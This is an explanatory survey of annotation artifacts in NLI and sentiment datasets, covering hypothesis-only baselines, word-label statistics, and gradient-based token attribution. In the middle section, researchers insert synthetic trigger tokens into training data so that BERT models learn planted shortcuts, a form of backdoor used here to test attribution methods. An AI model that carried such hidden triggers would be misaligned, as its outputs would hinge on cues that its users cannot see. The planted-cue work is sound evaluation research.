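# Token attribution for finding annotation artifacts and shortcut cues in text classifiers

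## What are annotation artifacts, and what counts as finding one?

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, and it usually learns to do so from examples that people have labelled. An annotation artifact is a pattern in those examples that correlates with a label only because of how people made the dataset. Classifiers learn such patterns easily. A common way to look for them is token attribution, which scores each word of a text by its importance to the classifier's output.

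A common example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence, called the premise, describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The second sentence, called the hypothesis, contradicts it: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Someone who never saw the premise could guess the label from the word "not". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses this premise because its other two hypotheses also contain giveaways. The hypothesis that follows from the premise replaces the woman and the men with "at least three people", and the one that may or may not be true adds a purpose, "to help provide for her family".

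These giveaways come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, had about 2,500 online workers read photo captions and write, for each one, a new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers found quick ways to do this. They could drop a detail to keep a caption true, or add a reason or adjective to make it merely possible. To make it false, they could negate something or write that the person is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The instructions probably encouraged these habits. Their sample answers for a caption about two dogs in a field included "There are animals outdoors" and some puppies running "to catch a stick", and "animals", "outdoors" and purpose clauses all turned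 up later as clues to the label. On this account, the problem is that the dataset has too many contradictions of one kind and too few of the others, even though no single example is wrong.

Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and the new hypotheses were even easier to label without their premises. Of Mistral's hypotheses that contained "not", 94% had the label contradiction. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

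### Tasks, datasets and models

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). SNLI has 570,152 such pairs, all with photo captions as premises. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which was collected in much the same way and has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set generated from templates to catch models that judge entailment by superficial features of sentence structure.

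Sentiment classifiers label a text as favourable or unfavourable. SST-2, one of the nine tasks in the *GLUE* (2018) benchmark, uses single sentences from film reviews. IMDB uses whole reviews, which are about ten times as long, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing according to Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page.

A modern classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes the label from those lists. Most classifiers in this literature are versions of BERT, a network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers fine-tune it by adding one output layer and continuing training on labelled examples of their own task. The main alternative in older experiments is the LSTM, a network that processes a text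 one token after another.

### What makes a correlation an artifact

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, give a definition that works for most purposes. Let f(x) be 1 if a text x has some pattern and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution the training examples came from, and D* the distribution an ideal version of the task would have. The pattern f is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label y in D but not in D*. Nobody can sample from D*, so applying the definition means imagining expert annotators carefully labelling the texts that the classifier will actually meet. Negation in NLI seems to be an artifact by this definition. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text from more natural conditions.

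Ratings in film reviews are harder to classify as artifacts. Some IMDB reviewers write "8/10" in the review, and classifiers learn to use it. But a high rating surely goes with a favourable review in any representative sample. Pezeshkpour and colleagues can call the rating an artifact only because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from prose that does not state the answer. What counts as an artifact therefore depends on how one defines the task, and that cannot be determined from statistics computed on D alone.

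Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, try to avoid the dependence with a stricter rule. In a task that tests language understanding, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" in a film review falls under the rule, since negation or sarcasm can reverse it. Their paper also has a simple model of how writers create the skew. Suppose there are two labels, and that a word starts out equally common with both. Each time the word comes up with the "wrong" label, the writer throws the example away with probability r and draws another. Among the examples that remain with that word, the share with the favoured label is

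1 / (2 − r).

A writer who discards half of the unwelcome cases thus raises the share from one half to two thirds. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples from the same writers does not change the skew and only makes it easier to detect.

The model of how skew arises is useful, but the rule is hard to accept. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, offers the counterexample "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. But changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses the sentiment, while changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect it. The two correlations can look the same in a table of counts, so recognizing that only "pizza" is a problem requires knowledge of the task.

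Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe features with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both and is irrelevant. Negation in NLI can be necessary, though it is far from sufficient in general. In one example, the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum, and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". If "not" were blanked out, nobody could tell what the label should be, so a model that ignored the word would be worse.

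We would expect token attribution to give "not" a high score both for a classifier that understands the sentence and for one that has never learned to use the premise. If there is a fault, it is in the rule that connects the word to the label.

### From artifact to shortcut

Such a rule is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes move, because it learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout,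 since the moons are smaller. All of these rules can score well on a test set from the same source as the training set, so high accuracy there doesn't show that the network avoided a shortcut.

A shortcut's cue is the word, words or pattern it responds to. A model relies on a cue if its predictions depend on that cue. A dataset can contain many cues that a given model does not rely on.

Some cues are single words, such as "nobody" in SNLI. Others are short sequences, such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call cues at the level of individual tokens "granular" and patterns over the whole input "abstract". The best-studied abstract cue is lexical overlap, where the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model could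 get this right merely because the hypothesis contains no new content words. The same model would also wrongly predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge". Training on MultiNLI does little to correct this error, since McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the overlap rule and only 261 that break it.

Token scores suit word-level cues much better than abstract ones. If the cue is "nobody", a good method can rank that word first. But when the cue is overlap, no particular word is responsible, so highlighting "actor", "paid" and "judge" gives a reader little help in identifying it.

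### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say they have "found an artifact" may mean that a cue is in the data, that a model relies on it, or that the cue determined one particular prediction. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Researchers can show that a cue is in the data without examining the model someone wants to use. One way is to count how often each word occurs with each label, using a measure such as pointwise mutual information, which compares the joint frequency of a word and a label with the frequency expected by chance. Another is to train a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that receives only the hypothesis, not the premise. On SNLI, such a classifier is right about two thirds of the time, while always choosing the most common label would be right about one third of the time.

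That model may behave quite differently. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. A fine-tuned RoBERTa that had never seen the new premises gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. So it was using the premise most of the time, despite its training data. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs".

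In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found more mixed results with an automatic test. They replaced each premise with one from another random example, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer, and measured how often a model changed its earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI did so between 46.9% and 81.8% of the time. The rate was 97% or more on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with weaker clues in its hypotheses. It was also above 95% in reading comprehension, even though classifiers given only part of the input do very well there. Strong clues in the data therefore do not reliably predict that a model will rely on them.

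Whether a model relies on a cue is a question about its behaviour, so the direct way to test it is to change the input. Counterfactual edits do this one text at a time, and challenge sets such as HANS do it in bulk. Either kind of test can mislead. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model using only word overlap could pass their test almost perfectly, because random pairs of sentences share few words. HANS can instead exaggerate a model's reliance on overlap. Joshi and colleagues found that a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI was right on 12.9% of the HANS pairs with full overlap but no entailment, and on 82.5% of the high-overlap pairs without entailment in MultiNLI's own development set. Some of the failure on HANS probably comes from unfamiliar grammar.

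Token attribution is suited to claims about a single prediction, as is instance attribution, which ranks the training examples by their importance to that prediction. A model can rely on a cue in general without the cue determining a given prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues showed this with 100 IMDB reviews that contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped BERT's prediction for 9% of the reviews, and replacing it with the most misleading rating possible flipped 38%. The model used ratings, but in most of these reviews the rest of the text was enough to keep the prediction unchanged. Adding up token scores over many reviews can suggest that a model relies on a cue, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat the result as a list of candidates and check them by editing the texts.

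### Why researchers plant cues

All of this assumes that the attribution scores are right, but different methods can disagree about the same word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four common attribution methods on one SST-2 sentence and one BERT model. One method scored the word "eastwood" highest in the sentence, two scored it lowest, and the fourth scored it in between. A developer who suspected that the model had attached a sentiment to certain names could not have used these scores to confirm it or rule it out.

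Natural cues are of little use for deciding which attribution method to trust, because nobody has a full list of the cues a trained model uses. If a method ranks an unexpected word first, the ranking may be wrong, or the word may be a shortcut that no one knew about. Asking people which words should matter doesn't help either, because the model may rely on words that people would not.

Bastings and colleagues therefore add the cue themselves. They invent tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, insert them into copies of real examples and label each copy according to its inserted tokens, regardless of the surrounding text. In the simplest version, one token means label 0 and another means label 1. In harder versions, a token determines the label only when a second one is present, or the label depends on the order of two tokens. The altered examples make the dataset 20% larger.

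On a test set where every text has the planted cue, a model trained on the mixture should be right almost every time, and a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. Bastings and colleagues got at least 99.7% accuracy for the first model and 50% for the second. Since nothing else in those texts predicts the label, the first model must be using the planted tokens, and a faithful attribution method has to rank them at the top.

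The drawback of this certainty is that the cue is unnaturally reliable. A planted token of this kind always predicts the correct label, whereas "not" in SNLI sometimes predicts the wrong one. Planted cues can be weaker, though. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to MultiNLI hypotheses so that a quarter of the examples had it, and 90% of those were neutral.

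## How much do hypothesis-only baselines reveal?

Researchers know what the cue is when they plant it themselves, but not in a real dataset, so the usual first check is to train a classifier on only part of each example and see how well it does. This classifier is called a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) breaks the procedure into four steps. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the shortened training set, and measure its accuracy on the shortened test set.

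Partial-input baselines for NLI nearly always keep the hypothesis and drop the premise. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a model that receives only one of them should do little better than always choosing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues explain why deleting the premises from an existing NLI model's test examples is no substitute for training a model on hypotheses alone. A model trained on pairs has never been trained on examples without a premise, so nobody could tell whether its answers came from clues in the hypothesis or from the unfamiliar format.

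### The first results

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. Given only the hypotheses, it classified 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% on test pairs from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on pairs from other genres, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. A logistic regression and a neural model without premises gave similar results, so the clues are simple enough for quite different classifiers to learn.

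In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried the same idea on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They used InferSent, a model built on a bidirectional LSTM. The accuracies below are for the test set, except for MultiNLI, which uses the development set.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Labelled pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
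|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Automatic word swaps | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | Automatic, with workers' labels | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | Exam questions, with workers' labels | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules, with workers' labels | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
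| MPE | Simplified captions, with workers' labels | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | One adjective added or removed, with workers' labels | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Pronouns replaced by nouns | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Relative to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, the gains are largest where workers wrote the hypotheses, which fits the idea that artifacts come from writing habits. In percentage points, though, SPR gains slightly more than MultiNLI, and the four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest. The model gave every example in those four the same label, and a few thousand examples may have been too few for it to learn anything else.

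Not every gain is evidence of an artifact. SPR has hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and the model scored 86.6% on it without premises, while the best published result with premises was 80.6%. Some of that accuracy may come from world knowledge, since judges usually are aware of what they dismiss. Poliak and colleagues find that easier to justify than learned quirks of a dataset. The gain on FN+ is harder to justify. Its creators produced many of the negative examples by replacing a word with one that has a different meaning, and some of the results are ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". A model could learn to reject ungrammatical sentences without knowing what they mean.

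### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues also used their fastText baseline to split the test sets into "easy" examples, which it had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then trained three of the strongest NLI models of the time on full pairs. On SNLI, the models labelled 92.4% to 93.4% of the easy examples correctly, but only 69.4% to 72.7% of the hard ones. The gap was wider on MultiNLI. On the familiar genres, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 64.1% for the best model, DIIN, and from 85.3% to 55.8% for the weakest, DAM.

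Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts and owe most of their success to the easy examples. But easy examples were only slightly overrepresented among DIIN's correct answers on SNLI, making up about 72% of them compared with 67% of the test set. Accuracy does drop on the hard examples, though reliance on artifacts isn't the only possible cause. The hard examples are the ones that one classifier got wrong, so they probably include a disproportionate number of ambiguous and mislabelled pairs, which are difficult for any model. The hard scores also limit how much the models can have relied on artifacts, because a model that had learned only what fastText learned would get every hard example wrong, and these models got around 70% of them right on SNLI.

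Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy examples and training on the rest can create new artifacts. If someone removes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction.

### Which words give the label away

A baseline's accuracy doesn't identify the clues. For that, researchers usually rank words by how strongly they go with each label. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

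PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, and 95% of the occurrences of "nobody" are in contradictions. The PMI of "nobody" and contradiction is then ln(0.95 / (1/3)), or about 1.05. A word unrelated to the label would have a PMI of 0.

Rare words distort this ranking. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of 1.10 and would rank above "nobody". To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues used add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 to the counts before computing PMI. "Nobody" then has 1,050 of 1,300 occurrences in contradictions, which lowers its PMI only to 0.89. The rare word has 110 of 310, and its PMI falls to 0.06.

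Gardner and colleagues replace the smoothing with a statistical test. It follows from their rule that no single word should carry information about the label. Let p̂ be the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, p₀ the share expected under the rule (1/3 for SNLI), and n the number of occurrences. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ).

For "nobody" the numerator is 0.617 and the denominator is 0.0149, so z is about 41. The table also includes the rare word and a very common word that is only slightly associated with one label. All three sets of counts are invented.

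| Word | Occurrences | Share with its main label | PMI | PMI with add-100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 1,000 | 95% | 1.05 | 0.89 | 41 |
| A rare word | 10 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.06 | 4.5 |
| A very common word | 50,000 | 40% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 32 |

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI with a strict correction for the number of tests, which puts the threshold for z at about 5. The rare word falls short of it, while the common word passes easily even though its PMI is too low to stand out. The same happened in the real data, where the two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment was "there". "For" and "to" often introduce a purpose, so they may well come from the purpose clauses that workers added to make a hypothesis neutral.

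The test has the opposite weakness to PMI, since almost any imbalance becomes significant in a large enough dataset. A word that occurs 10,000 times passes if about 36% of its occurrences have the same label, which would hardly help a classifier. Gardner and colleagues therefore checked whether trained models respond to high-z words. They took an ALBERT model trained on SNLI and gave it single words, each once as the premise with no hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with no premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, which is about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2.2 points.

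So the model had picked up associations with single words. Whether it had picked up the mild ones is less clear, because the top 50 words for a label can include extreme ones like "nobody" as well as "to" and "for", and averaging over all 50 doesn't separate them. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a one-word input is very unnatural, and a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

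Negation is the best-known artifact in SNLI, but it can explain only a small part of fastText's 67% accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues found "no" in 1.2% of the contradictions in the training set and "nobody" in 0.1%. The figure for "nobody" looks too low. Proebsting and Poliak counted 592 uses of "Nobody" with a capital N in a set of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, 93% of them in contradictions. If the labels are balanced, that is roughly 1.2% of all contradictions in the set. Gururangan and colleagues may have counted "Nobody" and "nobody" as different words.

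"Sleeping", the most frequent of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction, occurs in 3.2% of SNLI contradictions. If no hypothesis contained two of the five words, and each word guaranteed a correct answer, together they would cover 6% or 7% of contradictions, or a little over 2% of the dataset. By comparison, fastText beats the most common label by nearly 33 points. The top contradiction words in MultiNLI are more frequent, but none occurs in more than 7.6% of contradictions.

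Most of the accuracy must therefore come from a large number of weaker clues. Proebsting and Poliak trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the ten most informative words in SNLI, and it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Hypothesis length is also a clue, which no ranking of words would show. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Someone who searches SNLI and finds only "nobody" and "no" has found the clues that are easiest to recognise but missed most of the signal.

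### Artifacts that a baseline misses

A hypothesis-only baseline's score depends on the model used. On MultiNLI, fastText reached 53.9% and InferSent 55.5%, and Elazar and colleagues later got 61.7% on the same data with T5-1.1-large, a much bigger pretrained model. A hypothesis-only score is best read as a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal, since a low score may only mean that the model was too weak or had too little training data.

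Even a perfect hypothesis-only model would miss some artifacts. Feng and colleagues show this by putting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that the two together determine the label.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
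| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label, but the two together determine it. If the examples consist only of these nine combinations, hypothesis-only and premise-only models both stay at chance, while a model with the full input gets every label right without understanding any language. Word statistics don't reveal the shortcut either, because the PMI and the z of every code word are exactly 0.

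A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect lexical overlap, because measuring overlap requires the premise. SICK may be a dataset where this matters. InferSent gained nothing from SICK's hypotheses alone, but Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier that negation, word overlap and relations like that between "dog" and "animal" predicted its labels well.

To look for hidden artifacts in SNLI itself, Feng and colleagues trained a BERT model on the hypothesis plus one word, the last noun of the premise. Hypotheses alone gave 70.1% accuracy, adding the noun raised it to 74.6%, and the full premise gave 88.3%. The 4.5-point gain from the noun equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly predicts contradiction, apparently because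 children near a camera in the training captions tend to be smiling at it.

Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That is convincing for "camera", but less so for their other example, where the extra noun is "train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys." Trains can be toys, so a reader given only that noun and the hypothesis might well guess entailment too. Some of the 15% probably comes from valid use of partial information from the premise, so I would not treat it as a measure of how many hidden artifacts SNLI has.

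SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, is a stronger example. Its creators chose wrong answers that would fool a group of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones. BERT, given the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that filtering against weak baselines may produce data just difficult enough to defeat those baselines.

### What models do with the whole pair

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a high hypothesis-only score that any model trained on the same data must be ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this directly by writing 600 examples with edited premises, half based on SNLI and half on a related task in which the model predicts whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. One SNLI hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a lush green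 field. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. One author made the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without knowing the intended labels and mostly agreed with them.

A model that relied only on clues in the hypothesis would get nearly all of these wrong. A word-counting model with access to the full text did almost as badly, scoring 16% on the SNLI half. RoBERTa averaged 73% across the six possible label changes in SNLI and got about three quarters of the examples from the other task right. This is far better than a model that ignored the premise could do, but well below the 91% that the same model scored on ordinary SNLI pairs.

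Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. There were only 50 examples of each change, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but the shortfall is still too large to be noise. It also fits the workers' habit of adding details to neutral hypotheses and removing them from entailed ones. Few of their detailed hypotheses follow from the premise, so a model trained on their work may have learned to treat detail as a sign of neutrality.

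Elazar and colleagues, with their random premises, are usually read as more pessimistic. Their overall results are indeed mixed, but the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested the base version of RoBERTa. It gave the new label for 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's SNLI edits, and it changed its answer for 73.4% of Elazar and colleagues' swapped MultiNLI premises. The tests are too different for the match to mean much in itself. Still, one team describes a model that uses context and the other a model that often doesn't, on the strength of about the same number. (Elazar and colleagues couldn't run their test on SNLI. So many of its captions mention a man or a woman that a random premise often seems to be about the same person as the hypothesis, and in a sample of 50 swapped pairs "neutral" was the right label for only 70%.)

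Across the datasets they compared, models trained on full inputs nearly always responded to a swapped premise or its equivalent when a partial-input model beat the most common label by less than 10 points. When the gain was larger, reading comprehension models still used the whole input, but MultiNLI models often did not. A low baseline score therefore gives some reassurance, but only about partial-input shortcuts, and a high score is a reason to test the model.

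Ordinary test accuracy can't replace testing a model with swapped premises. Elazar and colleagues retrained T5-large on MultiNLI with extra examples that had a random premise and the label neutral. The rate at which the model responded to swapped premises rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the standard development set stayed at 89.3%.

Elazar and colleagues also found that labelled examples in a prompt can have a similar effect to training data. GPT-3 responded to 92.9% of swapped MultiNLI premises when the prompt contained only instructions. The rate fell to 66.0% with one example of each label and 62.0% with three of each, although accuracy on normal pairs went up. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of MultiNLI. The effect also depends on the model, since Flan-T5-XL stayed above 98% with and without examples.

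### Datasets written by language models

Language models now write many of the examples that crowd workers used to write, and the labels of these examples are easier to predict from the hypothesis alone. Proebsting and Poliak fine-tuned BERT on hypotheses that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote from the SNLI instructions. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 96%, compared with 72% for human-written hypotheses. A word-counting classifier that used only ten words scored more than 60% on each of the three datasets.

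The reason seems to be repetition. In the human data, the most frequent giveaway word for contradiction is "sleeping", which occurs 1,747 times. In GPT-4's data, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, and about a third of the contradictions contain it. Mistral began many entailed hypotheses with "There", which occurs 16,707 times, 99% of them in hypotheses labeled entailment. The roughly 2,500 crowd workers who wrote the human data shared some habits, but a single model wrote each generated dataset from one prompt. Proebsting and Poliak think "There" may have come from the example in that prompt.

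Reading through the data would not have exposed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. GPT-4's hypotheses also share some artifacts with those written by people. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the original SNLI correctly classified 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% of SNLI's. Proebsting and Poliak did not test whether models trained on the generated pairs ignore the premise, and they cite Srikanth and Rudinger as a reason not to assume it.

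More careful generation might avoid this. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 2,160 examples about Southeast Asian culture, in English and eight regional languages, which native speakers then checked. Their prompt required the three hypotheses for each premise to differ in length by at most four words. It banned contradictions made by adding "not", neutral hypotheses with "might" or "possibly", and several words that a pilot study had linked to particular labels. They then discarded or rewrote every example that a word-counting classifier or an existing NLI model could label correctly. Only about 2% of the candidates passed the first round.

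As a final check, Chomphooyod and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models the hypotheses without the premises. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell from 77–88 to 21–29. Random guessing would give 33, so the researchers conclude that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts.

That conclusion requires a trained baseline, but this one appears to have been prompted. The full-input scores in the comparison match those Chomphooyod and colleagues got by prompting the same models without any training examples, in most cases to the second decimal. If so, the check left out the third of Feng and colleagues' four steps. An artifact is a quirk of one dataset, and a model has to learn it from that dataset's labels. A prompted model could exploit clues that SEA-NLI shares with older datasets, but not clues that are new to SEA-NLI. "Neutral" is also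 a reasonable answer whenever the premise is missing. A model that always gives the same answer gets an F1 of about 17 on three balanced classes, so scores in the twenties may mean only that the models strongly favoured one label.

The prompted models missed a cue in the length of the hypotheses. Chomphooyod and colleagues also tried a rule that labels examples by hypothesis length alone, with the longest as entailed, the middle ones as contradictions and the shortest as neutral. On the English version of the harder part of the dataset, this rule reached an F1 of 54, while the prompted models got 23 and 24. The researchers note that the rule's success partly comes from an excess of entailed examples there. But a classifier trained on the hypotheses could have learned both the excess and the length pattern.

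The filtering could have left other artifacts. It kept only the examples that two classifiers got wrong, which favours hypotheses whose wording points to the wrong label, much like the leftover uses of "no" that Gururangan and colleagues warned about. A prompted model that follows the usual associations between wording and label would then score below chance, and a trained one could learn to reverse them. But with 2,160 examples, a trained baseline might also fail for lack of data, as InferSent may have on the four smallest datasets in 2018.

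## How do gradients, integrated gradients and LIME score the words of a text?

Token attribution starts from a trained model and one text, unlike word counts and hypothesis-only baselines. Researchers usually use some version of gradients, integrated gradients or LIME. Gradients measure how the model's output responds to tiny changes in a word's embedding. Integrated gradients add up these responses as the input gradually changes from a blank text to the real one. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. All three methods have settings that can change which word scores highest.

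With two labels, a classifier turns the text x into one number f(x), the logit, and the sigmoid function σ turns the logit into a probability:

p(x) = σ(f(x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))).

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a logit of 5 means a probability of 99.3%. In the formulas below, x_i is the embedding of the i-th token.

### Gradients

Close to a given text, a network behaves almost like a linear function. If each embedding x_i changes by a small amount δ_i, then

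f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g_1·δ_1 + … + g_n·δ_n,

where g_i is the gradient of f with respect to x_i and the dot stands for the dot product. Each g_i has one number for every dimension of the embedding, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, borrowed this idea from computer vision. They took the absolute value of each number and drew the results as a heat map, with 60 numbers per word. For "I hate the movie", all three of their networks had the largest values at "hate".

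Li and colleagues also found a case where the gradients were misleading. A simple recurrent network correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients were large only in the second clause. The network classified that clause as positive on its own, so the negative prediction must have come from the first clause. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear models.

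Gradient methods give one number for each dimension of a token's embedding, which means 768 numbers per token in the standard BERT model. A heat map can show them all, but ranking words requires a single score for each word. Researchers have used the mean of the numbers, the L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). An example with two invented tokens and two-dimensional embeddings shows how much the choice matters.

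| Token | Gradient | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cue | (3, −3) | 0 | 6 | 4.24 |
| An ordinary word | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |

Both norms rank the cue first, while the mean ranks it last because its two large numbers cancel. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves in any direction. The mean reflects only the effect of increasing every coordinate by the same amount, which is rarely of interest. If we rotated an LSTM's embeddings by 90 degrees and adjusted the next layer to compensate, the classifier's predictions would stay the same, but the cue's gradient would become (3, 3) and the ordinary word's (−0.5, 0.5). The means would then be 3 and 0, which reverses the ranking, while the L2 norms would not change.

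The mean is even harder to defend in BERT, because a normalisation step directly after the embedding layer subtracts the average of each token's vector. Adding the same amount to every coordinate therefore has no effect on the model's output. If a researcher takes the gradient before this step, its components sum to zero for every token, so any differences between the tokens' means come only from rounding errors.

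### Gradient times input

Another way to get a single number is to take the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

score_i = g_i · x_i.

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived this from how a network looks up a word. If a word is represented as a vector with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, multiplying that vector by the embedding table gives x_i. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the 1 is g_i · x_i. Denil and colleagues used the absolute value of such scores to pick out important sentences from IMDB reviews.

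The score also approximates how far the output would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero, which is not what a gradient measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes "local" methods, which describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, from "global" ones, which describe a feature's effect compared with a baseline. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) applies the same distinction to text, calling the two sensitivity and saliency respectively. A model can be very sensitive to changes at a position even though the word currently there contributes little.

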